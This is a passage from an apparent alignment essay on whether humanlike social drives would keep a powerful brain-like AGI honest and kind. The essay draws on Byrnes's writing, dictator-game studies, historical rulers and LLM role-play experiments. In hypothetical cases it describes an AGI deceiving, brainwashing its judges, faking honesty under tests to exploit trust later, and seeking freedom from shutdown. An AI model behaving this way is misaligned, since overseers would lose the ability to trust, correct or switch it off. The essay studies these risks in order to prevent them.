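| Power goes to the governor's head | 50% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 35 | −15 |
| Both changes | 5% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 125 | 75 |

With these numbers, the governor's sympathy is enough to protect the farmer from either change alone, but not from both together. Appointing the judges removes the danger of a fine but doesn't weaken the sympathy. The change in weights halves the effect of every penalty, including both the fine and the governor's own distress. Approach motivation could therefore reduce concern for others even if the governor understood them as well as ever.

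Both kinds of change seem to occur in people. *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, a review of two decades of research, concludes that power makes failure seem less likely (a change in belief) and feel less painful (a change in the weight given to it).

In humans, the change in belief goes further than the facts justify. Guinote describes an experiment in which some students made decisions about regulations that they thought would affect other students. This power didn't make them any faster at their own coursework, but when they predicted when they would hand it in, they were more likely to underestimate the time they needed than students whose decisions affected nobody.

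A capable AGI would have no reason to inherit that mistake, but it would still make the justified change in belief, which requires no human drives. If the courts lost the power to fine it, an AGI that still expected fines would be wrong. A designer could preserve its caution only by hiding this change from it, and it could probably work out the truth. The same applies if the AGI became less likely to be caught.

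The change in weights looks more like a device for regulating an animal's behaviour. A dominant animal usually gets more food and fewer bites, so a general shift towards boldness would spare it from working out the odds each time. This is a guess about evolution, but it would explain why the boldness spreads to choices that have nothing to do with rank. A programmer wouldn't have to put such a device in an AGI. Byrnes lists moods among the human features he considers basically useless for making an AGI safe. But he hasn't settled whether an AGI could acquire some of the motives he does want without feeling humanlike emotions itself. If it couldn't, the emotions it needed might bring back the shift towards boldness.

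Learning could also produce what looks like a change in weights. An AGI that took risks thousands of times without being penalized might stop considering penalties at all, even in the rare situations where they still applied. Drivers who have never had an accident sometimes stop checking their mirrors. More experience would correct the habit only if those situations came up often enough, and a single one might do great harm.

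### How evolution could have made power sweet

The governor in the example wants the field and doesn't need to enjoy ruling, but some people seem to want power for its own sake. Fiske gave a need for dominance as one reason powerful people stop paying attention to others. Guinote describes dominance, the motivation to increase one's power over others, as the trait that best predicts who will rise. People with high testosterone tend to seek power, unless they also have high levels of the stress hormone cortisol. An AGI would have neither hormone, but a programmer could write a drive with a similar effect.

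Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, offered an evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts in 2008. It runs as follows.

1. Ancestors who gained power and used it to get more mates, and more food for their children, left more descendants.
2. Few people would support a would-be leader who announced this plan, and people don't lie well enough to hide it reliably.
3. Evolution could therefore favour people who sincerely believed that the present leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones.
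4. When such a rebel won, brain circuits that were there all along would make power feel good, and taking a larger share would seem fair.
5. The rebel would then behave much as the old leaders had, without ever having intended to.

On this account, past rebels who behaved this way had many children, so evolution kept their circuits. The rebel has no secret plan, even a subconscious one.

Yudkowsky supported the explanation with an example from his own experience. A journalist had written about him unfairly, and he was writing a story about how that felt. He realised that he could make the journalist look bad by telling only his own side, and that nobody would challenge him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that lasted a few minutes. One man's recollection is weak evidence, and some of the pleasure may have come from the prospect of revenge. He also resisted the temptation without much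 trouble, so even if the circuit exists, a person can override it.

If Yudkowsky is right, power corrupts only some kinds of minds. In an online discussion, someone predicted that power would corrupt an AI too, and another participant replied that the tendency comes from how humans evolved and is little evidence about minds with a different origin. That reply works well for an AI that people design from scratch, but it is less reassuring about a brain-like AGI with human social drives, because its designers would be copying those drives from humans, whose ancestors may have gained from abusing power.

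### Objections to the evolutionary explanation

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that, as he understood it, hunter-gatherer bands put pressure on adult men to stop any one of them from rising far above the rest. If hardly anyone could rule, evolution had few chances to shape how rulers behave. But Guinote cites a review of 150 years of ethnographic accounts, which found that small hunting and gathering societies had power structures that helped them keep the peace and perform religious rituals. A small advantage could also have mattered over many generations. One commenter suggested that a mechanism for making the most of a little power might overreact when somebody suddenly has a lot. Our taste for sugar may be similar, since it suited people who had only fruit and honey but serves us badly when sweets are plentiful.

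Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had treated people as too similar. Evolution can maintain several temperaments in one population if each does well when it is rare, and different institutions will then promote different people. Silicon Valley, in the commenter's example, gives power to a different group than elections do. Byrnes writes that he wouldn't want to be benevolent dictator of the universe, because so much responsibility sounds terrifying. If people vary this much, a designer could try to copy the temperament of people who don't find power appealing. But such people seldom seek great power, so we have little evidence of how they behave once they have it.

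A third commenter doubted that a separate drive is needed to explain why people enjoy power. Bored animals learn to play annoying games with each other and with their keepers, because an activity of the right difficulty with a striking result is rewarding in itself. People who like to test what they can get away with would enjoy power for the same reason. This could explain why petty officials are sometimes capricious, even though they haven't fought their way to the top as rulers often have. The commenter added that kings who inherit a throne often leave the ruling to their advisers, which would be odd if everyone enjoyed power.

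If this commenter is right, leaving a drive for power out of an AGI would protect people less than Yudkowsky's explanation suggests. Byrnes expects any workable brain-like AGI to need curiosity, and curiosity about what happens when one pushes people around could make an AGI cruel even if it had no wish to dominate. It might lose interest once it could predict people's reactions, but it could do a lot of damage before then.

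Studies of children don't settle which explanation is right. Guinote cites one in which high-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking ones did, even when the researchers had assigned the ranks. Children that young haven't spent years in power being flattered, so the effect can't depend on that. But they have had plenty of time to test boundaries and watch how older children behave, so they may still have learned it.

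### Status, fear and control

Byrnes has a different reason to doubt that evolution could have built a drive for status as such. In his account, the brain learns its concepts from scratch, without innate labels to identify them. Genes therefore can't specify in advance which pattern of activity will come to mean "my standing in the tribe", so they can't attach a reward to it.

He also doubts that genes could make people deceive themselves about one particular subject. He compares this to editing an untrained image classifier's code so that, after training, it will be confused about the shape of the tyres on one model of car, which no edit would achieve. Yudkowsky's rebel isn't exactly self-deceived, because the rebel has no secret plan to hide, but the explanation still needs genes that favour a fairly specific belief about who is corrupt.

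Byrnes explains people's desire for status as a result of Approval Reward, like norm-following and the wish for credit. If he is right, there is no separate status drive for a designer to delete. Keeping Approval Reward for the sake of honesty and pride would probably bring some status-seeking with it.

A drive for dominance could be simpler, because a frightened face is much easier to detect than a person's rank. Byrnes thinks the brain has separate circuitry for what he calls a drive to feel feared, and he sees no use for this drive in an AGI. If the drive is what makes power over others pleasurable, designers could leave it out, as they could leave out spite.

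Guinote cites research which found that people seek power mainly to gain more control over their own lives. Someone who wants a promotion so that nobody can cancel her holidays may stop wanting more power once her holidays are safe. An AGI that wanted only independence might likewise be content once nobody could switch it off, but people would then have lost their main protection against it.

An agent can want power as a means without having any human drive, because more resources and fewer people in its way would help with almost any goal, from curing a disease to collecting stamps. An agent that enjoys dominance wants other people's submission for its own sake. We could tell these motives apart by offering the agent the same results without the control. If rent started arriving by bank transfer, a landlord who only wanted the money would be glad, but one who enjoyed dominance would miss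 having tenants come to the door to plead for more time.

The two motives would also threaten people differently. An AGI that wanted power as a means might push people aside and then lose interest in them. One that enjoyed dominance would want to keep people around, weaker than itself and aware that they were weaker. Leaving out the drive to feel feared might prevent the second threat, but it wouldn't stop an AGI from pushing people aside.

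A brain-like AGI of the kind Byrnes describes could start out wanting power as a means and come to want it for its own sake, because control comes just before a great many rewards. People can come to want money in this way, and some keep wanting more even when there is nothing left they want to buy. The desire for control would last because control would keep leading to rewards. The AGI could then love power even though nobody had written a drive for it into the reward function. The kind of power it loved would depend on how it had earned its rewards. It might want more factories if it had earned them by running chip factories, or come to like overruling people if it had earned them that way.

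## Approval, shame and the chance of being caught

In the governor example, only the threat of a fine and the governor's own distress protected the farmer. Most people also hold back from taking a neighbour's field because they would be ashamed if anyone found out. Byrnes attributes this restraint to Approval Reward, and it would be valuable in an AGI that had learned to love power. But shame seems to need somebody who can discover the misconduct and whose opinion matters, and people may have little hope of catching a machine far more capable than they are.

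Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether this is a real problem. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as an argument between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist.

### The pessimist's case

The pessimist's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Approval Reward makes people want admiration and dread shame.
2. It keeps them from secret misconduct because they can imagine being caught.
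3. They imagine being caught only because it could plausibly happen.
4. A vastly capable AGI could find plans for which being caught was not even slightly plausible.
5. Nothing in Approval Reward would then hold it back.

Byrnes supports the second step with his own experience. He thinks he is more scrupulous about honesty than most people, and when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he finds himself picturing being caught and feeling ashamed. People can rarely rule out being caught, but an AGI might know that a particular lie would never come to light, and then it would have no reason to picture its exposure. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of similar strength because they can catch and shame each other.

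The AGI could lose its shame and still want admiration. Byrnes accepts that prestige is a real and sometimes strong motive, though he thinks some of his colleagues go too far in believing that people do almost everything for it and hide this from themselves. An AGI with this motive could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adoration than any human ever has. It would stay interested in people because it would need them as an audience.

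Knowing that one won't be caught is less certain to remove shame. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a huge spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out. Likewise, a thief who is sure of getting away with it may feel ashamed because the theft resembles earlier ones that somebody discovered. Shame could therefore outlast the danger of exposure, though thousands of lies without consequences could gradually wear it away.

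### The optimist's case

The optimist asks Byrnes to re-examine his fears. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, though he knows the person will be annoyed and think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, the pattern would be the opposite. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he dreads failing at this in private as well as in public.

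This is one man's introspection, but it is more informative than most because it separates dishonesty from disapproval, which usually go together. The pessimist could reply, as a commenter suggested, that being confident one is right may include expecting others to agree eventually. Byrnes could then still be seeking approval, but from a later, better-informed audience. An AGI with that motive would be dangerous if it could control what that audience believed.

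People also care how they would look to someone who can't see them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and they can't brainwash a cartoon character into thinking better of them. The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which the hero compliments them, and the optimist answers that this is very uncommon.

People have long distinguished between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* quotes the philosopher and economist Adam Smith: "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely." The optimist hopes that an AGI could want to deserve praise. Fear of exposure would be a poor substitute, because a ruthless AGI that feared being caught would behave well only until it had a very good plan.

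### How one reward could produce both motives

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains how Approval Reward could lead to both desires. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex's experiment has failed, and he thinks of faking the result.

1. Alex pictures Hugh's delight when he hears about the result. This makes the plan attractive.
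2. Alex also pictures what Hugh would think of the plan itself. This imagined Hugh knows everything Alex knows, including that the result is fake.
3. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so Alex feels bad immediately, before he has done anything.
4. The plan now looks worse, and Alex drops it unless something else outweighs the bad feeling.

Alex can satisfy the wish for future praise from the real Hugh by deserving it or by tampering with Hugh's beliefs, and a very capable agent may find tampering easier. The present aversion is a reaction to the plan as Alex understands it now. Deceiving the real Hugh next week would not win over the imagined Hugh today, so this motive gives Alex no reason to manipulate anyone. Byrnes takes this structure from Abram Demski, who pointed out in 2018 that a plan to brainwash a supervisor would generally score low if it were evaluated using the supervisor's current,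 unbrainwashed judgment.

Alex has both motives, so their relative strength matters. Suppose faking a result successfully would earn him 50 points in praise, getting caught would lose him 200, and admitting the failure would earn him 10 for candour. The imagined Hugh's reaction adds 5 points to an honest plan and takes 40 from a faked result. In the last row of the table, Alex has the power to turn Hugh into a worshipper, which is worth 1,000 points and appals the imagined Hugh ten times as much as faking does.

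| Plan | Expected future approval | Imagined Hugh's reaction now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the failure | 10 | +5 | 15 |
| Fake the result, 30% chance of being caught | −25 | −40 | −65 |
| Fake the result, 1% chance of being caught | 47.5 | −40 | 7.5 |
| Fake the result, no chance of being caught | 50 | −40 | 10 |
| Brainwash Hugh, 1% chance of being caught | 988 | −400 | 588 |

If Alex cared only about future praise, he would fake the result once the chance of being caught fell below 16%. Because he also feels an immediate aversion to faking it, he admits the failure even when he could never be caught. Honesty can therefore survive without the risk of exposure, contrary to what the pessimist thinks. But Alex still brainwashes Hugh, because the prize has grown faster than his disgust. Great power would offer an AGI larger prizes as well as impunity. For pride to keep it from misconduct,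 its aversion would have to grow with the seriousness of the misconduct, or it would have to limit how much it values being admired.

An AGI could also follow people's norms while slowly changing them to suit its other goals. The pessimist expects something like this, because human culture has drifted a long way with hardly anyone planning it. The optimist replies that an AGI with real foresight would notice the pattern in its behaviour, and that its pride would give it a reason to stop.

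The imagined judge may not understand the AGI's work. Demski gives the example of an AI inventing futuristic technology, whose supervisor couldn't follow its plans well enough to have an opinion on them. This matters less if the judge has to assess only the AGI's conduct. As Byrnes points out, a physicist can try to work in a way that Jesus would approve of, although Jesus had no views on string theory. But a judge who doesn't understand the technical details can't help much when the honesty of an act depends on them, such as when a simplified explanation might mislead.

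### Whether pride needs reminders

The pessimist's last argument is that pride can guide people for a while, but in the long run they need real experiences of winning approval and being caught. People sometimes start behaving badly when they have no social contact or when nobody can check their power. Adam Smith had a similar view of conscience, which he pictured as a spectator inside us. He wrote in 1790 that a real spectator often has to wake the inner one, and that we learn the most self-command from the real spectators who sympathise with us least. Absolute rulers meet few such people, because they choose their company and the people around them want to please them. Yet Smith also thought that conscience always has very great influence, even if it can't always support a person by itself.

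Research on pride gives the pessimist's view some support. Daniel Sznycer led a study of pride that Estrada reported on for the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018. He describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts that make others value them. His co-author Cosmides adds that people need to know before they act what will bring approval. If pride forecasts approval, it should become less accurate when nobody corrects it. A commenter on the story of Alex and Hugh made the same objection, that nothing would correct the imagined judge if its approval diverged from what is actually good.

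Byrnes replied that he is interested in what brains can do, even if few people do it. He believes some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He thinks this kind of pride grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval but is not a plan to get more of it.

The optimist suggests that the need for reminders may depend on some setting in the brain, which programmers could change in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this because of what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma.

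### The updating dilemma

A visceral reaction here is an immediate sense that something is good or bad. An AGI could learn such reactions to honesty and dishonesty from a signal that labels events for it, such as Hugh's approval. Its makers then have to decide whether to keep training the AGI on that signal indefinitely. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the dangers of either choice.

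If the training continues, the AGI's desires come to match whatever produces the signal. Hugh approves of what looks honest to him, so the AGI learns to look honest. Byrnes is pretty sure that a learner would pick up "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed when they catch somebody misleading them. New technology would also keep creating situations in which the honest action isn't the one that wins approval.

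If the training stops, the AGI's reactions stay the same while the world and its understanding of the world change. Suppose an AGI learned to dislike lying from conversations in which lying meant stating falsehoods. Later, it can predict people so well that it can lead them to any conclusion using only true statements. Doing so may not trigger its dislike of lying at all. A person facing a new kind of case could consult their social instincts again, but this AGI would have only the reactions it had when the training stopped.

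One commenter wasn't convinced that an AGI would be so badly placed, since Claude models can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had already argued in a footnote that such cases are less unfamiliar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He worries about cases as foreign to present-day writing as our world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

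A small experiment with learning programs shows both sides of the dilemma. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, put an artificial agent in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green target square. The agent lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and its only reward was the 0.4 points a simulated caregiver gave it whenever it reached the target. The agent learned to go there. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and as the agent kept learning, it soon stopped reaching the target at all.

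Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied them after the caregiver had gone. The agent kept reaching the target as often as if the caregiver had stayed. It even continued to improve in grids with five obstacles after the caregiver had trained it in grids with one. But when the researchers trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go round in loops that the network wrongly scored as good. Its internal reward rose while it reached the target less often.

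The agent with the well-trained network behaved much as the optimist hopes, acting on an absent judge's values when it had no chance of praise or blame. But it had only one simple value to learn and couldn't invent anything. Honesty is much harder to specify than a green square, and a vastly capable AGI would be far better at finding an inner judge's mistakes. It could find them without planning to, because ordinary learning would reinforce any thought that the inner judge wrongly approved.

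Great power would also make continued training less useful. People who were much less capable than an AGI, or afraid of it, would often approve of the wrong things, much as a teacher who can't detect plagiarism ends up rewarding it. Their feedback would then teach the AGI how to satisfy them but little about how to be honest.

Byrnes has no neat solution. He kept rejecting one plan because the training continued and the next because it stopped, until he decided that the dilemma is a fact of life that would affect humanity's future even without AGI. He now leans towards continuing the training, mostly because that is how people already live. He also hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about, much as he has never smoked because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. That would help only if the AGI's values were already good when it began protecting them.

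### Harm that nobody could discover

Byrnes's strongest example of good conduct without a risk of exposure is a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a series of increasingly wicked bargains. Eventually, Omega offers to give his wife a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect us. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse, as nearly everyone would. He contrasts this with an AGI whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. It starts with small violations that go unnoticed, learns that they increase its reward, and moves on to larger ones.

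Byrnes attributes the difference to the pain he feels at the thought of the aliens dying, which is itself a consequence. He also suggests that the brain learns to recognise people mainly when they are physically present, and stops adjusting that part of itself when they aren't. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even though such betrayal often goes unpunished. The brain would then partly solve the dilemma by continuing to learn, but only from reliable occasions.

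He later corrected part of this account. Stopping the updates doesn't by itself make anyone kind, and can just as easily preserve a phobia. Kindness depends on the reward responding to the right thing, which here is the belief that the aliens are well. The example therefore supports Sympathy Reward more than Approval Reward. It shows that a humanlike motive can operate when exposure is impossible, but it doesn't show that pride can.

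Byrnes concludes that some motives based on pride withstand extreme differences in power, but arise only in certain conditions. He describes two ways someone might become a proud wine connoisseur. The person may admire people who think highly of wine, or may love wine first, come to admire others who share that enthusiasm, and so feel proud of being like them. If an AGI acquired its honesty in the first way, from people it wanted to please, it would probably learn only to seem honest. Byrnes has more hope for an AGI that hates being confused and loves to understand things, because it might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being like them.

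He hasn't worked out exactly how that would happen, and he admits that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose anything so roundabout. His pessimist is terrified by the idea of relying on it under unprecedented conditions. At most, the argument shows that humanlike pride might survive great power. It gives no reason to expect that an AGI would have the right kind of pride unless its makers deliberately produced it.

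### Powerholders who think nobody is watching

Experiments on anonymity can show how much people's decency depends on being watched. The dictator game suits this question because the dictator has all the power and needs nothing from the other player. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Keith Shachat and Vernon Smith reported a $10 version in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Dictators took envelopes containing banknotes and blank slips of paper, and used the slips to keep the envelope equally thick however much money they left in it. About two-thirds of the dictators left nothing, compared with about a fifth in an ordinary version of the game.

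This result is weaker support for the pessimist than it looks, because the procedure differed from the ordinary game in other ways, and the secrecy may have suggested to people that the researchers expected them to be selfish. In 2012 Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder changed only whether the experimenter could identify the players, and found no significant effect on behaviour in the dictator game or two other games. Even in the 1994 version, about a third of the dictators gave something away, although nobody could ever credit them with it.

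In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes separated the wish to be generous from the wish not to look mean. They let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, in which case the other player would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third of the dictators left. They could have stayed and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the other player $1, so neither a wish for more money nor concern for the other player explains their choice. When the other player was never going to know about the game anyway, almost nobody paid to leave. The dictators who left apparently cared about what the other player would think of them.

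Accountability, meaning that people expect to have to justify their decisions, has a similar effect on leaders. Diana Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse found in 2012 that powerful leaders took less for themselves when they were accountable. In the pooled experiments on generosity, the effect of power also seemed to depend on whether others could see the good deed. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) suggests that praise from subordinates gives powerful people a false sense of superiority, which grows where there is little oversight. That is plausible, but Tobore cites no study for the claim about oversight.

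The experiments suggest that people differ a great deal in how much they depend on an audience. But the experiments can't show whether the dictators who gave in secret would keep giving through years of impunity. They all returned afterwards to lives in which other people could catch and shame them, so the games didn't remove the occasional reminders that the pessimist thinks pride needs.

### Rulers with and without a judge

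Rulers do experience years of impunity, although the historical record has the selection problems that make tyrants poor evidence. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Byrnes thinks Lee had plenty of power for 30 years and yet "stayed pretty sane and humble", but gives no evidence for this. In Lee's favour, his government had little ordinary corruption and he did give up the office, but his government also imprisoned Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament, without trial for more than 22 years.

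Lee also faced checks on his power, including regular elections and a dependence on foreign trade and investment. In 1988 the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court of appeal, found that the opposition politician J. B. Jeyaretnam had suffered a grievous injustice. The following year, Singapore restricted appeals to that court, which, whatever the reason, limited an outside court's ability to correct the government. Lee's career shows that long rule doesn't always end in madness or plunder, but it is poor evidence that pride alone restrains the powerful.

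The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius is a better example for the optimist. In his private notes, he warned himself not to turn into a Caesar and told himself to act as a pupil of Antoninus, his predecessor. Antoninus was dead and could no longer praise or shame him, so his role was much like Hugh's in Alex's head. But Roman emperors also had good reason to fear murder, and people who write themselves such reminders may already be unusually conscientious.

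Nero's reign fits the pessimist's view. He became emperor at 16, and ancient historians describe his early government, guided by Seneca and Burrus, as fairly good. His conduct grew worse after Burrus died and Seneca withdrew from court. But he had already had his mother killed, and he was also growing up, so losing his advisers may not have been the main cause.

George Washington was restrained towards citizens whose good opinion he wanted, and much less so towards people whose opinion of him mattered little. He cared a lot about his reputation, and he gave up command of the army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. He also held people in slavery. When he lived in Philadelphia as president, Pennsylvania law would have freed some of them after six months in the state, so he arranged to send them out before then. In a 1791 letter, he asked his secretary to do this under a pretext that would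 deceive both them and the public. He did free the people he owned in his will, which suggests that his conscience had some influence. An AGI's pride might likewise restrain it only towards people whose approval it valued.

### Telling pride from caution

Good behaviour in front of an audience doesn't show whether an agent has internalised honesty or only fears exposure, and neither does most behaviour in private. If an agent stood to gain 10 points from a lie and lose 10,000 if caught, fear alone would keep it from lying whenever it put the chance of being caught above about 1 in 1,000. Its makers could leave it apparently unwatched a hundred times and see it behave perfectly each time, because it suspected they might be watching.

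The two motives lead to different choices when the agent is certain that nobody will find out, or when honesty and approval conflict.

| Situation | An agent that fears exposure | An agent that has internalised honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A useful lie with a 1% chance of ruin | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| A useful lie that it is certain nobody can detect | Lies | Tells the truth |
| A useful lie that the listener wouldn't mind discovering | Lies | Tells the truth |
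| An important truth that everyone will resent | Keeps quiet or lies | Tells the truth |

It is hard to make a capable AGI completely certain that it won't be caught, because it would suspect a test. The situations in the last two rows are more practical, since they work even if the AGI knows that people are watching. They also persuaded Byrnes that his own honesty didn't come mainly from fear. It would also be a useful sign if an AGI reported its own undetected mistakes when doing so meant losing something it wanted.

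A patient and ruthless AGI could also pass these tests, by telling people unwelcome truths and accepting some resentment now so that it can exploit their trust later. A test could rule this out only if telling the truth made the AGI lose more than it could ever gain from people's trust. If the AGI could one day gain control of everything, there may be almost no truth that would make it lose that much.

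## Which drivers could be designed out

If tests can't reliably distinguish an honest AGI from a dishonest one that is waiting for an opportunity, a lot depends on how its makers build it. They would write its reward function and have some influence over what it learns from and what position it holds. They could leave out some causes of corruption and adjust others by making a drive stronger or weaker. Situational drivers lie in the AGI's circumstances, so its makers could only try to offset them.

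The ratings in the last column are judgements, since nobody has built such a machine.

| Driver | Source | Possible change | Cost | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite and provocation | Human drives | Omit | The AGI may read hostile people less well | Fairly sure that programmers could omit them, less sure of the cost |
| Pleasure in dominance | A human drive, or learning that control brings rewards | Omit the drive | None that anyone has identified | Fairly sure about the drive, but the AGI could still learn the pleasure |
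| Bullying habits | Watching people | Filter what the AGI sees, and don't reward the habits | It knows less about people | Unsure |
| Boldness that grows with power | Probably human moods | Retune by fixing the weight on penalties | Too much caution if the weight is high | Fairly sure, though real risks would still shrink |
| Inattention to people | Little need, limited time | Retune by rewarding attention | It may watch people without caring about them | Moderately sure |
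| Sympathy that is too weak or that the AGI learns to avoid | A human drive combined with learning | Retune its strength | Strong sympathy can override people's wishes | Unsure, because nobody knows the right setting |
| Concern that depends on what people can do to the AGI | A human drive | Retune by changing what makes a person seem important | Possible distress about too many people | Unsure |
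| Shame that depends on getting caught | Approval Reward | Retune by encouraging pride in honesty | Some flattery and status-seeking | Unsure |
| Independence from humans | Situation | Offset by keeping the AGI dependent | Slower and less useful work | Very sure that it remains whatever the drives, unsure that offsets last |
| Freedom from sanction | Situation | Offset with inspections and divided authority | The same | The same |

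### Spite, provocation and dominance

Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the brain has a setting that marks the person one is thinking about as a friend or an enemy. The "enemy" setting turns sympathy into spite, and the wish for approval into an urge to pick fights. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an easy way to leave spite and provocation out of an AGI would be to fix this setting permanently at "friend".

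An AGI without spite could still stop a bully, because it would sympathise with the victims and could work out how to help them. It also could not avoid feeling sympathy by coming to see a suffering person as an enemy, though it could still do so by looking away or seeing the person as unimportant.

The drawback of designing out spite is that an AGI that had never felt it might fail to recognise it in others. On Byrnes's account, part of the brain learns to recognise a feeling such as anger from the brain's own experience of it. When attention turns to someone else, the brain briefly ignores signals from its own body, and the same part then responds to how the other person seems to feel. Byrnes thinks developers might have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training, or find some other way round the problem.

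People could also exploit an AGI that saw everyone as a friend. *Social drives 1* points out that you can manipulate someone who cares about you through the feelings you show. A very capable AGI would recognize most faked emotion, but it might still give in to a person who had worked himself into a real rage to get what he wanted.

The drive to feel feared looks easier to remove. The AGI would need to recognise fear in order to comfort people, but it wouldn't need to enjoy being feared.

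Byrnes describes his accounts of particular drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Even if he is wrong about how the brain produces spite, programmers could still leave spite out, because the AGI would have only the innate drives they wrote. The bigger worry is that human compassion might depend on spite in some way he has missed, in which case the remaining drives might not produce compassion at all.

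### What an AGI could still learn from people

An AGI with no drive for dominance would still observe people who have one. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a rough test of whether an AI can pick up human responses to rank from people, because they learn mainly by predicting human text and nobody programmed a drive for rank into them.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six language models play superiors and subordinates, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. "I" and similar words made up 1.66% of its words as a superior and 2.32% as a subordinate, while "we" and similar words made up 3.66% as a superior and 2.94% as a subordinate.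 Two of the six models showed no clear difference.

The characters were also more persuasive when they outranked the person they were trying to persuade. Their success rate rose from 25.0% to 30.9% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 15.7% to 18.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5. They also complied more often with unsafe requests from superiors than from subordinates. The rates were 7.4% and 5.2% for GPT-5, and 9.8% and 6.1% for GPT-4.1. All six models showed differences in the same direction on both measures. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the paper reports Qwen's compliance as 11.5% and 8.1% in one comparison and 7.3% and 5.5% in another.

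These results are about deference more than corruption. Vijjini and colleagues measured how the characters talked, whom they persuaded and whether they obeyed, but not whether a superior cared what happened to a subordinate. Still, the models reproduced some of the ways people behave around rank without a drive for rank. The researchers think the patterns in persuasion and obedience come mainly from the initial training on text, since a later stage of training hardly changed them. But they compared that stage only with another stage that came after the initial training, and that other stage could have contributed too.

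When the researchers told GPT-5 not to show the obedience effect, it complied with 0.3% of unsafe requests from superiors and 0.2% from subordinates. The gap nearly closed, mostly because the model refused almost all unsafe requests from both groups.

Models with power over money behaved less like people. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game, using ten wordings of the task and repeating each ten times. Most models typically split the money equally, whereas people in the same role give away about 28% on average. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen tended to be more selfish than the others.

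The models may have learned what people call fair rather than how people act, or later training may have taught them to give a safe answer. Their generosity also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Gemini gave away far more when the amount was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency, and some longer background instructions made several models more generous.

Role-play in text is weak evidence of what an AGI would do with real power. A model that plays the dictator in a dictator game never receives the money, and no real person gets less if it keeps everything. A model that plays a head chef can't dismiss anyone, and it depends on its developers as much as it does when it plays the sous chef. The conversations in the role study ended after at most 15 turns, too soon for a model to get used to impunity. A model may also recognise a well-known experiment and give the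 expected answer.

A language model playing a boss largely produces what a boss would be likely to say, much as a novelist can write a convincing tyrant without becoming one. A brain-like AGI would instead choose its actions based on the reward it expected from them.

But bullying can bring rewards, so leaving out the drive would not be enough. If threatening a supplier got chips delivered sooner, an AGI that had learned the habit from people could keep it even if it took no pleasure in the supplier's fear. Filtering what the AGI watched might delay the habit, but an AGI that knew nothing about bullies would be worse at protecting people from them. Filtering would also be limited to its early experience, because once it was acting in the world, it would learn from whatever worked there.

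### Three ingredients for a social drive

Installing good drives looks harder than leaving out bad ones. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three ingredients that an AGI would need before anything like Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward could work.

The AGI would need concepts of human emotions with labels that the reward function can use, because concepts learned from scratch have no labels. Programmers could give the AGI humanlike emotions and copy the way the brain labels them. They could instead let it watch people and then search its network for the patterns that correspond to emotions. Byrnes leans towards this second method. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because the hard part is how an emotion such as misery relates to everything else in the world, and the AGI has to learn that.

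Any of these methods could go wrong. Humanlike emotions might bring back the moods that seem to make powerful people bold. A search could find a pattern that merely tends to accompany happiness, such as smiling, and the AGI would then work to make people smile. Even a correct label could become wrong as the AGI's concepts changed, because of the updating dilemma. A detailed account of how human emotions work would help with all the methods, but nobody has one.

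The AGI would also have to use these concepts when it noticed people or thought about them. Face and voice detectors would help, as would a built-in reward for paying attention to people. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to care only about people and to rely on people's wish to see animals treated well. He notes that people mostly have this wish when it requires no sacrifice from them.

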